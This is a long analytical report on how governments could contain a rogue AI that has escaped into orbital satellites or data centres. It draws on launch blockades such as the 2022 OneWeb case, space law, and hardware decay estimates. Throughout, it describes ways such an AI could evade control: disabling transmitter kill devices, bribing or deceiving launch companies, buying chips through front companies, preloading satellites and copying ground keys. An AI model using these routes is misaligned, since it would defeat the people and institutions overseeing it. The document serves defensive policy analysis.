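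Later military satellites came closer to the targets. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) says that Block IIR GPS satellites could keep to their specified accuracy for up to 180 days without contact with the ground, by measuring their distances from one another and exchanging the results. ITT's *Evolution of the GPS Navigation Payload* (2009), a presentation by the company that made the equipment, gives the same figure and says that accurate operation would last only 14 days without this mode. The Milstar military communications satellites, which the United States began launching in 1994, could also pass traffic among themselves without ground relay stations, according to the U.S. Space Force's *The Legacy of Milstar 1*.

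The GPS figures are design targets for a very precise service. A GPS satellite whose clock and position had drifted would guide a missile poorly, but its computer and solar panels could still work perfectly. Galaxy 15 ran for 262 days without commands, although nobody had designed it to go that long. Six months is therefore probably closer to a minimum than a maximum for a well-built satellite with an AI looking after it. Cutting only its ground control would probably not make it fail within weeks. Wear on its chips, panels and other parts, or a lack of propellant, would eventually stop it.

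### What an AI on board would change

Galaxy 15 had no one on board to slow its wheels. An AI that could occasionally fire the satellite's thrusters might have kept the panels facing the Sun for years, since the satellite still had more than a decade of life left when Intelsat recovered it. In low Earth orbit, an AI might not even need propellant to slow the wheels, because many satellites there can do it with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field.

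The reset would also be less reliable against a rogue AI. Losing power cleared Galaxy 15's fault because the fault was temporary, but an AI's changes to permanent memory would survive. Intelsat was also the only one trying to contact Galaxy 15 when it restarted. After a power loss at a rogue AI's outpost, the AI's helpers or copies on Earth might be trying to contact it too, so the defenders would want to jam their signals as it restarted.

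Safe mode could still help the defenders if the AI ran on the payload. A spacecraft in safe mode typically leaves its payload off, and human operators can need days or weeks to return it to full service. The AI would stay off until someone sent the right command, unless it had already changed the bus software to turn its chips back on automatically.

Operators might make that change for it. Safe mode stops the work that customers pay for, so engineers are developing onboard software that handles faults without entering safe mode. The same software would help an AI keep its chips running through an attack on its power. Marshall's goals included a safeguard against this kind of independence: however much a satellite did for itself, it always had to be able to receive commands, and no fault could prevent ground controllers from taking over. Even with no AI working against it, Galaxy 15, a commercial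 satellite launched 24 years later, did not meet that standard.

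## Refused launches and blockade: OneWeb in 2022 and the law

A satellite can run for months without commands from the ground, but it eventually wears out, and its replacement has to arrive on a rocket. A government that controls the rocket can refuse to launch it, as Russia did in March 2022. A Soyuz carrying 36 broadband satellites for the British company OneWeb was on its pad at Baikonur, the spaceport Russia runs in Kazakhstan, when the Russian space agency announced that it would not launch the rocket unless OneWeb and the British government accepted its terms.

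### Russia's terms and what they cost OneWeb

RussianSpaceWeb's *Roskosmos stops the 14th OneWeb mission* follows the dispute day by day. The rocket rolled out on the morning of 2 March, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine, for a launch on 5 March. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the space agency Roscosmos, gave OneWeb until 21:30 Moscow time on 4 March to guarantee that nobody would use the satellites for military purposes. He also wanted the British government to give up its stake in the company. According to Fortune (2022), Britain had paid $500 million for that 45% stake when it helped rescue OneWeb from bankruptcy.

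OneWeb could hardly give the guarantee because it marketed its services to armed forces, as Fortune (2022) later reported. Within hours, the British business secretary refused to sell. On 3 March OneWeb's board suspended all the company's launches from Baikonur, and the next day the rocket went back to its assembly building.

OneWeb never got the satellites back. Western technicians took them off the rocket, packed them in sealed containers and left Baikonur before 20 March, but Russia would not authorise the shipment home. It tried to exchange them for rocket parts, according to Advanced Television's *Russia seeks OneWeb swap for Soyuz parts*. After Roscosmos changed its leadership, Russian officials hinted in October that they might return the satellites, but no deal followed. RussianSpaceWeb reports suspicions that Russian industry wanted to copy the design. Data Center Dynamics values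 the satellites at about $50 million, but SpaceNews reports that OneWeb took a charge of $229.2 million for the satellites, the postponed launches and part of its prepaid launch insurance.

OneWeb still needed six launches to complete its network, and hardly any rockets were available. According to Foust's *The launch market squeeze*, four new large rockets were behind schedule, United Launch Alliance had sold all its remaining Atlas 5s, and Western satellites could not fly on Chinese rockets. That left SpaceX, whose Starlink network competes with OneWeb. SpaceX could make room by postponing Starlink launches, and it reached an agreement with OneWeb less than three weeks after the board's decision. India's space agency also agreed to launch some of the satellites.

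The first replacement flight took off from India on 23 October 2022, 232 days after the cancelled launch was due. It brought the network to 462 satellites, according to ISRO (2022), the Indian space agency. SpaceX then launched 120 more on three flights, and India launched the last 36 on 26 March 2023. Via Satellite (2023) puts the total at 618, of which OneWeb needed 588 for global coverage.

In May 2021 OneWeb planned to start global service in 2022, according to SatNews (2021). NDTV's *Sunil Mittal-Backed OneWeb Completes Fleet To Offer Global Internet* reported that in March 2023 OneWeb's chief executive expected global coverage by the end of that year. That is a delay of about a year, but Russia may not have caused all of it, since OneWeb itself had asked to move its January 2022 launch to March. Russia's refusal to launch did not affect the satellites already in orbit, which were serving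 customers north of 50 degrees latitude.

Russia's withdrawal also left five European government missions, booked on Soyuz launches from French Guiana, without a rocket. SpaceX eventually launched four of them. The fifth, a French military reconnaissance satellite, waited until March 2025 for Europe's new Ariane 6. A cut-off evidently lasts much longer for a customer who cannot or will not use the available substitute.

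The International Space Station survived a longer interruption. After the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, NASA grounded the remaining shuttles until July 2005. Russia alone kept the station running, with Soyuz capsules carrying the crews and Progress freighters bringing food, water and fuel. The station's partners cut the permanent crew from three to two to save supplies, and in December 2004 the two men on board had to eat less until a freighter arrived. Major construction depended on the Shuttle's cargo bay, which the smaller Russian ships could not replace, and it stopped from late 2002 until September 2006.

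In both cases one willing supplier was enough to defeat the cut-off. To cut off a rogue AI's outpost, governments would need nearly every supplier to refuse. But OneWeb went more than seven months without a launch, even though it had money, lawyers and a government among its owners. An AI that had to conceal who was buying the rocket would probably need longer to find another supplier.

### How many suppliers a blockade would have to cover

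The OECD counts only 12 countries that could launch satellites into orbit on their own by mid-2026. Most of them launch rarely. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* attributes 193 launches in 2025 to American companies, 93 to China and 17 to Russia. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, an independent catalogue, lists 329 launch attempts worldwide that year, so these three countries made more than nine in ten of them.

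The market is even more concentrated by company. SpaceX launched 85% of all spacecraft in 2025. Its share was 69% in the second quarter of 2026, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). Six American companies made 47 of that quarter's 81 launches, China made 26 and Russia made four.

Three governments could therefore stop almost all the world's launches by giving orders at home. Shutting down the internet would require far more governments to cooperate. But two of these three governments are rivals of the United States, and any one of the three could keep an outpost supplied.

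### Stopping a shipment between the factory and orbit

The factory is the earliest place to stop a shipment. Governments already restrict what the few makers of advanced chips can export. Restrictions on new sales would not affect chips the AI had already stockpiled. An AI could also hide its purchases, because an orbital data centre may use the same chips as data centres on the ground, and a front company could order them through several dealers. Satellite factories are harder to hide because a plant that makes hundreds of satellites a year needs workers, suppliers and transport to a spaceport, though its owner could describe an AI satellite as a broadband satellite. Inspectors with a court order should be able to close such a plant, unless its government protects it.

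Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the foundation of space law, requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reviews whether payloads would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's treaty obligations. This gives the government ample grounds to refuse a launch for a rogue AI once it knows the AI is involved. But the review depends largely on what the applicant says about the payload, and the FAA can approve a whole class of payloads, such as communications satellites, at once, so a front company with plausible paperwork might well pass.

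A company can also ignore a refusal and launch from another country. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission had turned down its application. The commission found out afterwards and fined Swarm $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit. To prevent this, regulators in different countries would need to share their refusals quickly, and launch companies would need to check that a foreign customer's licence was real.

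Inspectors could examine the hardware at the spaceport. OneWeb's satellites reached Baikonur by cargo plane on 16 February 2022, 17 days before their scheduled launch. Technicians had mounted them for launch by 24 February, and the rocket rolled out six days later. During those weeks, an inspector could have compared the satellites with the licence, weighed them and looked for undeclared chips. Once the nose cone was closed, inspection would have meant taking the rocket apart. A quick check might still miss something, particularly in a satellite's software, so inspectors would do better to see it at the factory as well.

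The cancelled launch also shows how many parties can stop a rocket on the ground. Kazakhstan owned the land, Russia ran the pad, the French company Arianespace had sold the launch, and a British company owned the satellites, which came from an American factory. Russia stopped the launch without force by refusing to carry it out, then held the satellites by refusing an export permit. A government could do the same at its own spaceports, and would need police or soldiers only if the launch company defied it.

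After liftoff, there is little time to stop a rocket, which reaches low Earth orbit in roughly nine minutes and cannot turn back. Launch site staff can destroy some rockets by radio if they go off course, but others carry a system that does this automatically, which may leave nobody on the ground able to stop the flight. An outside government would need an interceptor missile close to the rocket's path and would have to decide to fire before anyone could check the cargo. Hitting the rocket before it reached orbit would create far less lasting debris than attacking a satellite, because most of the wreckage would fall back to Earth. But it would be an armed attack on another country's rocket, possibly over a third country.

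Once the cargo is in orbit, surveillance networks can track it, and the defenders have days or weeks before the outpost can use it. New satellites typically start in a low orbit and climb, and a cargo craft must find the outpost and dock. This is a good time to jam or hack them, because most satellites need instructions from the ground before they start work. OneWeb, for instance, first made contact with each batch and then moved it into its working orbit. But an AI could load those instructions before launch, and the defenders would then have to grab the spacecraft, disable it or let it through.

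A journey to the Moon takes days at least, which gives the defenders more time to act but also more space to watch. David's *Could the moon ever be blockaded?* describes a planned US Air Force experiment, the Cislunar Highway Patrol System, that would track objects between the Earth and the Moon. Tracking would reveal a supply ship only if the defenders could tell it apart from legitimate traffic to other lunar bases.

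### If one state refuses to join

OneWeb's satellites weigh about 150 kg each, so the cancelled Soyuz would have carried about 5.4 tonnes of them. If everyone else stopped launching and Russia matched its 2025 total of 17 launches, each with the same load, it would deliver 612 satellites a year, almost enough to replace OneWeb's entire network. They would weigh about 92 tonnes, or roughly 3% of the 2,700 tonnes of spacecraft that BryceTech estimates the world launched in 2025.

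Russia could spare less than these figures imply, since it needs most of its rockets for its own crews and satellites. Even so, one state with a modest launch capacity could probably keep an outpost of a few hundred small satellites going indefinitely, provided it could get the chips. It could not support rapid growth towards the hundreds of thousands of satellites that some companies want. If China refused to join the blockade, the blockade would not stop growth either.

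A government might refuse to join a launch ban because it doubted that the AI was really out of control, or suspected that its rivals wanted to hold back its space programme. The AI might also offer it something, such as computing power or stolen secrets. Inviting the government's inspectors to examine the evidence, and applying the same ban to every country, would probably persuade it more than threats would. If that failed, the others could cut off the parts it needed from abroad. Shooting down its rockets would risk a war between nuclear powers, which could easily do more harm than the supplies the rockets carried.

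### If the AI influences a launch company

An AI could reach orbit more quietly by deceiving or bribing people at a launch company. SpaceX's head of commercial sales told a conference in 2022 that the company kept reserve slots and could move Starlink satellites off a rocket to make room for a customer. That flexibility rescued OneWeb, but it would also help an AI get its own satellites onto a flight at short notice, especially if the same company built the satellites, owned the rocket and filled in the forms.

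Government inspectors at the factory and the launch pad would be the main defence, and they would have to answer to someone outside the company. American companies launch about once every two days, so full inspection would need a large permanent staff. In an emergency, a government could ground every flight until it had checked each payload. But if it suspected SpaceX, grounding the company would stop most of the world's new satellites from launching, including some the defenders wanted. The government would probably have to let some flights resume within weeks, starting with those whose payloads it had opened and inspected itself.

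The AI might not need to deceive anyone if it paid enough. Fabian (2002), in *Force Protection In An Era Of Commercially Available Satellite Imagery*, gives two examples of how companies behave under pressure. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations banned sales of satellite images to Iraq. The deputy head of the French firm SPOT said his company would have broken the ban if a competitor had been willing to sell. In an American war game in 2001, representatives of real space companies played themselves and refused to cut off the enemy because they had contracts to honour. SpaceX's later treatment of Russian troops shows that a company can also act quickly against a customer, but governments should not count on companies to do so without an order.

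### Adapting the naval blockade

Fabian, then a US Air Force major studying at the Naval War College, wanted to keep commercial satellite images from an enemy. Diplomacy was slow and failed if a single supplying country disagreed. In 1999, persuading the satellite operator Eutelsat to drop Serbian state television took over three months, even though most of the countries behind Eutelsat were American allies. Buying up all the images, as the United States did with one company during the war in Afghanistan, became too expensive as suppliers multiplied. Bombing a ground station in a neutral country could start another war. Fabian proposed combining diplomatic, economic and military pressure in a "space blockade" with five phases that could overlap.

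The blockading state would first declare what it was banning, where and from when, and how satellite owners could show compliance. It would next deploy jammers, lasers and other weapons, because the law has long treated a blockade that nobody can enforce as invalid. It would then seek voluntary compliance through diplomacy, regulation and payment. If a company kept selling, the blockader would temporarily jam or blind its satellite and warn the owner, which Fabian compares to a shot across a ship's bow. It would destroy the satellite only if the owner ignored the warning.

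Fabian recognised that a satellite, unlike a ship, cannot be turned around, so he redefined the goal of a blockade. The blockader need not stop an imaging satellite moving, because it is useless to the enemy if its shutter stays closed. The same reasoning applies to a rogue AI's communications, which defenders can block while the satellites continue on their orbits. It does not apply to supplies such as chips, which are useful once they arrive, and jamming a cargo craft's radio may only delay their arrival. Defenders therefore have to stop cargo mostly on the ground.

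His phases do work well on the ground. A launch company has property, staff and contracts to protect, so a declared ban with a credible penalty would probably deter most of them. Warnings would have less effect on the AI, which might use the time to stock up or bring its shipments forward. Governments might therefore prefer to impose the launch ban first and explain it the same day. The final phase is also less attractive than it seemed in 2002, because the Chinese missile test of 2007 showed how much debris a single destroyed satellite can leave.

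A blockade might achieve a good deal without stopping everything. CSIS's *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?* draws this lesson from Iran's closure of the strait in 2026. Iran controlled neither the sea nor the air above it, but it frightened off commercial ships with a small amount of force and the threat of more. The article argues that a country could disrupt low Earth orbit in the same way. Nearly 80% of working satellites fly below 800 km, within reach of many ballistic missiles, and about 30 countries had such missiles in 2023. Destroying a few satellites, or just scattering fragments, would raise the risk for every operator.

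The comparison with Iran is more helpful for the people and companies an AI would depend on than for the AI itself. Launch companies and their insurers want predictable risks, so a threat to seize their assets could drive most of them away from a suspicious customer, even if no government controlled space. Iran succeeded by making most shippers unwilling to sail, but an outpost might need only a few deliveries a year, and insurance premiums would not deter it. Ships also have to leave the Persian Gulf through one narrow channel, whereas rockets can reach orbit from many places. The nearest equivalent to the strait is the short list of spaceports.

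By CSIS's reasoning, an AI with a few manoeuvrable satellites could also disrupt orbital traffic without controlling orbit, and could threaten the defenders' launches in return. The article warns that normal traffic is hard to restore after such a disruption. The United States would lose the most because it benefits most from space.

### What the law allows

Refusing to launch from one's own territory is the easiest measure to defend. The Outer Space Treaty makes space free for all states to use, but it does not oblige any state to provide a rocket. Russia may have broken a contract when it declined to launch OneWeb's satellites in 2022, but it probably did not break space law. Article VII of the treaty also gives states a reason to be careful about their customers, because it makes them liable for damage caused by objects launched from their territory. A government that let a rogue AI launch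 satellites from its territory could face claims for damage those satellites cause.

Interfering with another country's launches or satellites is much harder to justify. Bellflower (2009), in *The Influence of Law upon Command of Space*, concludes that no state may limit another's access to space unless some other rule of international law permits it. He rejects strategist Everett Dolman's plan for the United States to leave its space treaties, seize control of low Earth orbit and impose a "police blockade" on every spaceport. A country acting alone to blockade a rogue AI could end up doing something very similar. But the Outer Space Treaty grants freedom of access to states, and an AI is not a state. If the country that registered a satellite captured by the AI agreed to have it jammed or disabled, the main legal objection would disappear.

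The UN Security Council could authorise a blockade against a state's wishes. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order measures without armed force, including the "complete or partial interruption" of trade, radio and other communications. That would cover an embargo on launches and an order to close ground stations, and every member would have to obey. If such measures were inadequate, Article 42 would let the Council use force, including a blockade. Article 42 mentions only air, sea and land forces because it dates from 1945, but the Outer Space Treaty applies the Charter to space.

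The UN Security Council would first have to find that the AI threatened international peace, and any of its five permanent members could veto the decision. Three of them, the United States, China and Russia, make nearly all the launches, so the Council could compel a smaller launching state to join the blockade but could not compel any of these three against its will. Without the Council's approval, an armed blockade of another country's spaceports would be a use of force against that country. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists a blockade of ports or coasts as an act of aggression.

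Jamming is governed by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, which forbids harmful interference with stations that follow its regulations. The ITU cannot punish anyone, and its constitution leaves states free to run military radio equipment largely as they wish. The constitution also allows a government to cut off private communications that endanger national security. If the state responsible for a captured satellite withdrew its radio licence, the satellite would probably lose its protection against interference, but the defenders would still have to avoid jamming neighbouring satellites. The ITU's regulations also require every satellite to have a device that lets operators on the ground switch off its transmitter. However, Galaxy 15 did not respond to its operator's commands to shut down, and a rogue AI would probably disable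 the device.

Even if the Council had not acted, a state could use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. In *“Using the Force” Against “Rebel Scum”*, Mercado (2025) considers a case quite close to that of a rogue AI, in which a terrorist group uses a satellite to coordinate attacks on the United States and the state that owns the satellite cannot or will not stop it. Many governments and lawyers accept a right of self-defence against the group then, though Mercado calls the law unsettled.

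The laws of war would also require the attack to aim at a military target, use no more force than necessary, avoid excessive harm to civilians and cause no needless suffering to fighters. Mercado concludes that destroying the satellite with a missile would probably be unlawful, because the debris would endanger every country's spacecraft. Engineers prefer non-destructive options for much the same reason. Mercado finds that a cyberattack that disabled the satellite would probably be lawful, unless it permanently disabled something civilians relied on, such as satellite navigation. By the same reasoning, jamming only the AI's own links should be easier to justify than either.

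Mercado assumes that an armed conflict with the group has already begun, which avoids the hardest part of the problem. The laws of war were written for people, and they generally cover a conflict with a non-state group only if the group is armed and organised and the fighting is serious. An AI that had directed deadly attacks might meet that test, at least if courts treated it as a group or linked it to human helpers, but one that had escaped into orbit and harmed nobody almost certainly would not. In that case, governments could rely on licences, criminal law and the consent of the satellite's owner, but they would struggle to justify attacking a foreign spacecraft that the AI controlled. Bellflower notes that the United States recognises a right to act first against an imminent threat, but other countries might not agree that a silent satellite posed one.

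American commanders would also face a legal obstacle at home. Mercado explains that the main law authorising force against terrorists covers al-Qaeda, the Taliban and forces associated with them. A rogue AI fits none of these categories. The president might claim constitutional authority to defend the country in an emergency, but a blockade lasting years would have a stronger legal basis if Congress had authorised it in advance.

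## Orbital data centres: how long they would run without new launches

A launch ban would weaken an orbital data centre only as fast as its parts wore out. Nobody has run one for long enough to measure how fast that happens, so any estimate has to rely on chip failure rates from data centres on the ground, radiation results from a few laboratory tests, and experience with Starlink's satellites, which carry far less computing power.

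### What is in orbit and what SpaceX may build

The hardware so far is small. Starcloud-1 weighed 60 kg and carried one Nvidia H100, a chip that companies on the ground install by the thousand. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that Chinese state media have announced plans for an industrial-sized "Space Cloud" by 2030.

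SpaceX's Starmind is by far the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, authorised up to a million satellites. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 metres and their altitude as 500 to 1,002 km.

SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite, until November 2038 to launch half the constellation and until November 2040 to launch all of it, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. The company had asked the FCC to waive such deadlines and the bond that an operator forfeits if it misses them, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC set deadlines but required no bond, so SpaceX would risk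 its licence, but not a deposit, if it missed one.

SpaceX may never build most of the constellation. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, expects a pilot fleet at most and cites four cost models that put computing in orbit at roughly one and a half to more than three times the price on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but SpaceX has also warned investors that the plan is unproven and may not pay, according to Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026). Forethought is more optimistic and thinks orbital data centres could match costs on the ground if launch prices fell from about $1,500 to $100 per kilogram. So for the next few years, there would probably be only test satellites and perhaps a pilot fleet for an AI to capture.

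### How many rockets could supply it

SpaceX eventually wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX said in its stock market filing that this "will require thousands of launches per year". The plan depends on Starship, a giant reusable rocket, and Canales counts about 145 Starship flights a year that American regulators have approved or cleared. Starship had reached orbit only twice by the end of November.

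Forethought also uses a ceiling of 145 flights a year, which it estimates would allow about half a gigawatt of new computing annually. In one of its scenarios, 1,095 flights carry about 4 gigawatts, or 3.7 megawatts each. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would take about 27,000 flights. SpaceX must therefore be counting on new permits and either much lighter satellites or a more powerful rocket.

On the same figures, if 9% of chips were lost each year, all 145 flights together could replace the losses of an outpost of about 6 gigawatts, with nothing left over for growth. One flight a year could do the same for an outpost of about 40 megawatts, so a ban on supplying a pilot fleet would have to be almost perfect.

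### How fast the computing would decay

Forethought bases its annual loss figure of 9% on a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips that Meta ran on the ground. The cluster had 419 hardware failures in 54 days.

If the same share of the surviving chips fails each year, the fraction still working after t years is

C(t) = (1 − f)ᵗ

where f is the share lost each year. At 9%, this gives 0.91⁵, or 62%, after five years. Half the chips are gone after ln 0.5 / ln 0.91, or about 7.3 years. For a satellite with one chip, such as Starcloud-1, the 62% would be the chance that it still worked at all.

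Forethought's 9% annual failure rate is less certain than it looks. If each of Meta's 419 failures had ruined a different chip, the annual rate would be about 17%, so Forethought must have excluded roughly half of them. That makes sense on the ground, where a broken cable or power supply can be replaced without losing the chip. In orbit nobody can replace those parts, and a chip without power or a connection is useless. On the other hand, a restart clears many faults, and chips in orbit would be safe from dust and humidity. Forethought is also inconsistent about radiation, since one passage includes it in the 9% and another excludes it. A lower and a higher rate are therefore worth considering too.

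| Chips lost each year | Working after 1 year | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 91% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |

If the AI lost half its chips, it could keep running, but it would think more slowly or run fewer copies of itself. If it could manage with a tenth of the original chips, it would have enough for about ten years at the 20% annual failure rate and 24 years at 9%, though something else would probably break first.

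Solar panels are unlikely to be the main limit on how long the data centres run. Forethought assumes cheap silicon cells like Starlink's, which lose 8% of their output a year and so produce 66% of the original after five years. To have full power at that point, the builder would fit about 1.5 times (1 / 0.66) the panel area that the satellite needs when new. After that, the panels would fall short of the original demand, but many of the chips would already have failed and stopped drawing power. If 9% of chips fail each year, demand falls slightly faster than supply, and the surviving chips never run short. If 5% fail each year, the panels would become the tighter limit after about 13 years, and computing capacity would halve only a few months sooner than it would from chip failures alone.

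This result holds under worse assumptions. If the panels lost 12% a year and the chips 9%, power would not become the limit for about 12 years. The main reason for doubt is that some small satellites with little protective glass lost 10 to 15% of their output in their first six months. An AI that could influence the design might ask for the cells that traditional spacecraft use, which lost about 0.18% a year on one Chinese satellite but cost over a hundred times as much per watt. The AI would gain little from them, because its chips would still fail.

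### Thrusters and air drag

Starlink's satellites steer with electric thrusters that expel argon, and SpaceX rates them for five years. Forethought expects orbital data centres to use something similar. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) says Starmind's thrusters would raise the satellites to their working altitude, hold them there, steer them around other objects and take them out of service.

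The five years run from each satellite's launch, not from the start of a ban. If the owner had been renewing the fleet steadily, some satellites would be almost due for retirement when launches stopped, and the rest would follow over the next five years. Satellites could also outlast their rating. An AI could make their thrusters last longer by letting the satellites drift further before correcting their orbits.

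Once its thrusters fail, how long a satellite stays in orbit depends on its altitude. At 500 km there is still enough air to bring it down within a few years. From 700 km the fall takes decades, and from 1,000 km centuries. Large, light solar panels increase drag and shorten these times. Turning the panels edge-on to the direction of travel reduces the drag. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, this doesn't reduce their power, because the Sun is always to one side and the panels can face it while travelling edge-on.

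Solar storms heat the upper atmosphere and make it swell, which increases drag. In February 2022 a moderate storm brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, which were still at 210 km. Satellites at their normal altitude of about 550 km could correct for the drag with their thrusters, but an outpost with worn-out thrusters could not. Storms of the most severe class come about once every 150 to 500 years, so the chance of one during a seven-year ban is only 1 to 5%.

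### Radiation higher up

Drag would have little effect on an outpost at 1,000 km, but the outpost would receive far more radiation than one in a lower orbit. According to Forethought, a chip behind 10 mm of aluminium receives about 150 rads (a unit of radiation dose) a year at 550 km and 1,000 to 2,000 at 800 km. When Google exposed one of its AI chips to a proton beam, the memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, but nothing failed permanently up to 15,000.

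At 550 km, a chip would take 13 years to reach even the lower figure. At 800 km, it would take one or two years. Forethought's rule of thumb is that the number of trapped protons rises about tenfold for every 300 km of altitude, so a chip at 1,000 km would receive roughly 5,000 to 9,000 rads a year. It would pass the highest dose Google tested within about two to three years.

This matters because the layout that SpaceX submitted in March had no satellites below 686 km and put half of them between 946 and 1,002 km. The licence also covers two bands below 600 km, but Canales notes that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites higher. SpaceX is unlikely to put half its chips where they would be ruined in three years, so it presumably expects to use thicker shielding or hardier chips. Forethought estimates that launching a 20 mm shielding shell would cost about $200,000, compared with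 about $9 million for the chips inside the satellite. Nobody can add the shell after launch, so a captured fleet would have only the shielding it launched with.

Memory errors would not necessarily stop an AI, because error-correcting codes repair most flipped bits and a satellite can reload a model from a clean copy. Neither repairs permanent damage, and nobody has published tests showing how these chips fail beyond 15,000 rads.

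### Collisions

Debris has done Starlink little damage so far. Its satellites make over 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year, or 35 to 40 each, and Forethought found no confirmed loss to debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of operation. An AI could presumably steer as well as SpaceX's software does if it knew which objects were approaching, but much of that information comes from the ground. SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths about once an hour, and other operators check their own satellites' paths against them.

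Jamming an outpost would cut it off from these warnings, so its opponents might want to keep sending them to prevent a collision. They could broadcast the positions of other spacecraft during short, announced breaks in the jamming, using a format that could carry no other information.

If many thrusters wore out at about the same time, collisions could end a full-sized constellation years before chip failures would. In SpaceX's March layout, 11,131 satellites share a single ring about 725 km up, spaced 4 km apart. A satellite that slipped ten metres lower would catch up with the one ahead in about three days, so the ring is safe only while nearly every satellite can keep correcting its position. A pilot fleet of a few hundred satellites would have much more room.

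Other parts are less likely to determine how long the satellites run. Reaction wheels usually last 15 years or more, although steering problems cause about a fifth of all spacecraft failures. Batteries could matter for the half of Starmind in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, which would pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. Their batteries would charge and discharge about 16 times a day, or 30,000 times in five years. A satellite with a dead battery would lose power each time it entered the shadow and have to restart when it came out.

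### Running and growing after a cut-off

An outpost's lifespan without new launches would depend mostly on its altitude. Below 600 km, worn-out thrusters and drag would probably end its operation within five to ten years of its satellites' launch. Around 700 km, a small fleet might keep a useful part of its computing running for a decade or more. Near 1,000 km, radiation could ruin lightly shielded chips in two or three years, but well-shielded chips might outlast those in the lowest orbits.

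These are rough ranges, and a shared design fault could make any of them too long. But no known kind of wear would stop an outpost within months. The satellite Galaxy 15 ran unattended for 262 days. A government that needed to stop the AI this year could not do so by refusing launches.

The outpost's growth is much easier to stop. SpaceX usually spends one to three days checking new Starlink satellites and another 15 to 17 days raising them to their working altitude. An outpost supplied in the same way could gain capacity for about three weeks after the last launch, and after that its capacity could only shrink.

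The AI could still get more out of its remaining chips by improving its own software. Training a much larger successor would be harder, because the links between satellites are slow. Forethought puts today's commercial laser links at 1 to 100 gigabits a second, orders of magnitude less than the chips in a training cluster need. Google has proposed flying satellites in tight clusters to reach 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits a second per link, but even that might not be enough to train the largest models.

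Meanwhile, chips on Earth would keep improving. Forethought estimates that the work they do per watt increases five to ten times every few years. If that takes four years, a data centre on the ground that then replaced its chips would have five to ten times its original computing power. An outpost that started with the same computing power would have 69% of it left, which is between a seventh and a fifteenth of what the ground data centre would have. This relative decline may be the most useful effect of a launch ban, as long as the new chips on Earth are not running copies of the same AI.

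### What still depends on the ground

An AI that controlled Starmind would still need a way to communicate with Earth. In SpaceX's design, the data centre satellites send nearly all their traffic by laser to one another and to Starlink satellites, which pass it down to ground stations. Each satellite also has a backup radio for tracking and commands. SpaceX told the FCC it would use this radio only "temporarily and sporadically", to fix a satellite's lasers. The FCC restricted the backup radio to two narrow bands, 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz for downlink and 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz for uplink (David, 2026, *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*).

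A laser link works only if the satellites at both ends point at each other. If the AI had captured Starmind but SpaceX still controlled Starlink, SpaceX could command its Starlink satellites to stop linking to Starmind. That would cut the AI's main connection without jamming or affecting Starlink customers. The AI would have only the backup radios, which use frequencies its opponents knew, and it would need its own ground antennas to use them.

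This option would no longer be available if a single intrusion captured both networks. SpaceX could make that less likely by running them with separate keys, control rooms and staff, though it would lose some of the savings from owning both.

A Starlink outage showed how much a constellation can depend on a few central programs. On 24 July 2025, Starlink users around the world lost service for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president of Starlink engineering, blamed a failure of internal software services that operated the core network. The satellites were unharmed. People with access to those programs could evidently interrupt service from thousands of satellites at once. The outage was too short to show much about how long the satellites could fly safely on their own.

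An AI on an orbital data centre could run copies of such programs in space, but it would have to get the code, the keys and fairly recent tracking data before anyone cut it off. Shutting down the ground software would therefore work best without warning. If the AI was using Starlink itself, a shutdown would also disconnect every legitimate customer, including Ukrainian troops.

Measures that protect AI models from theft could also make it harder to retake satellites from a rogue AI. Forethought argues that models would be harder to steal from orbit, where there are no staff to bribe and no sockets to plug into, and suggests building satellites without docking ports or external data connections. It still regards the ground segment as the most vulnerable part of the system. If an AI moved control from the ground to the satellites, the same precautions would keep out engineers trying to regain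 it.

### Whether an owner on Earth means control

Some writers say that moving data centres into orbit could put them beyond the reach of governments. Leicht says nobody can physically get to the hardware, and Forethought adds that AI developers could exploit legal uncertainty about whose rules apply to computing in space.

The owner, SpaceX, is still on the ground. It has factories, launch sites and employees in the United States and, since its stock market flotation in June 2026, public shareholders. A court can fine the company, freeze its accounts or order its engineers to turn a satellite off. Other governments can also complain to the United States, which "remains internationally responsible for SpaceX's activities" under the Outer Space Treaty, as the space lawyer Gregory Radisic told Newsweek.

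Licences give regulators further leverage, at least in principle. In its March filing, SpaceX asked the FCC to cancel Viasat's licences, alleging that Viasat had operated satellites in certain radio bands without authorisation for over seven years. SpaceX was attacking a competitor, so its account may be one-sided. If it is accurate, a company can ignore the rules for years before its regulator acts.

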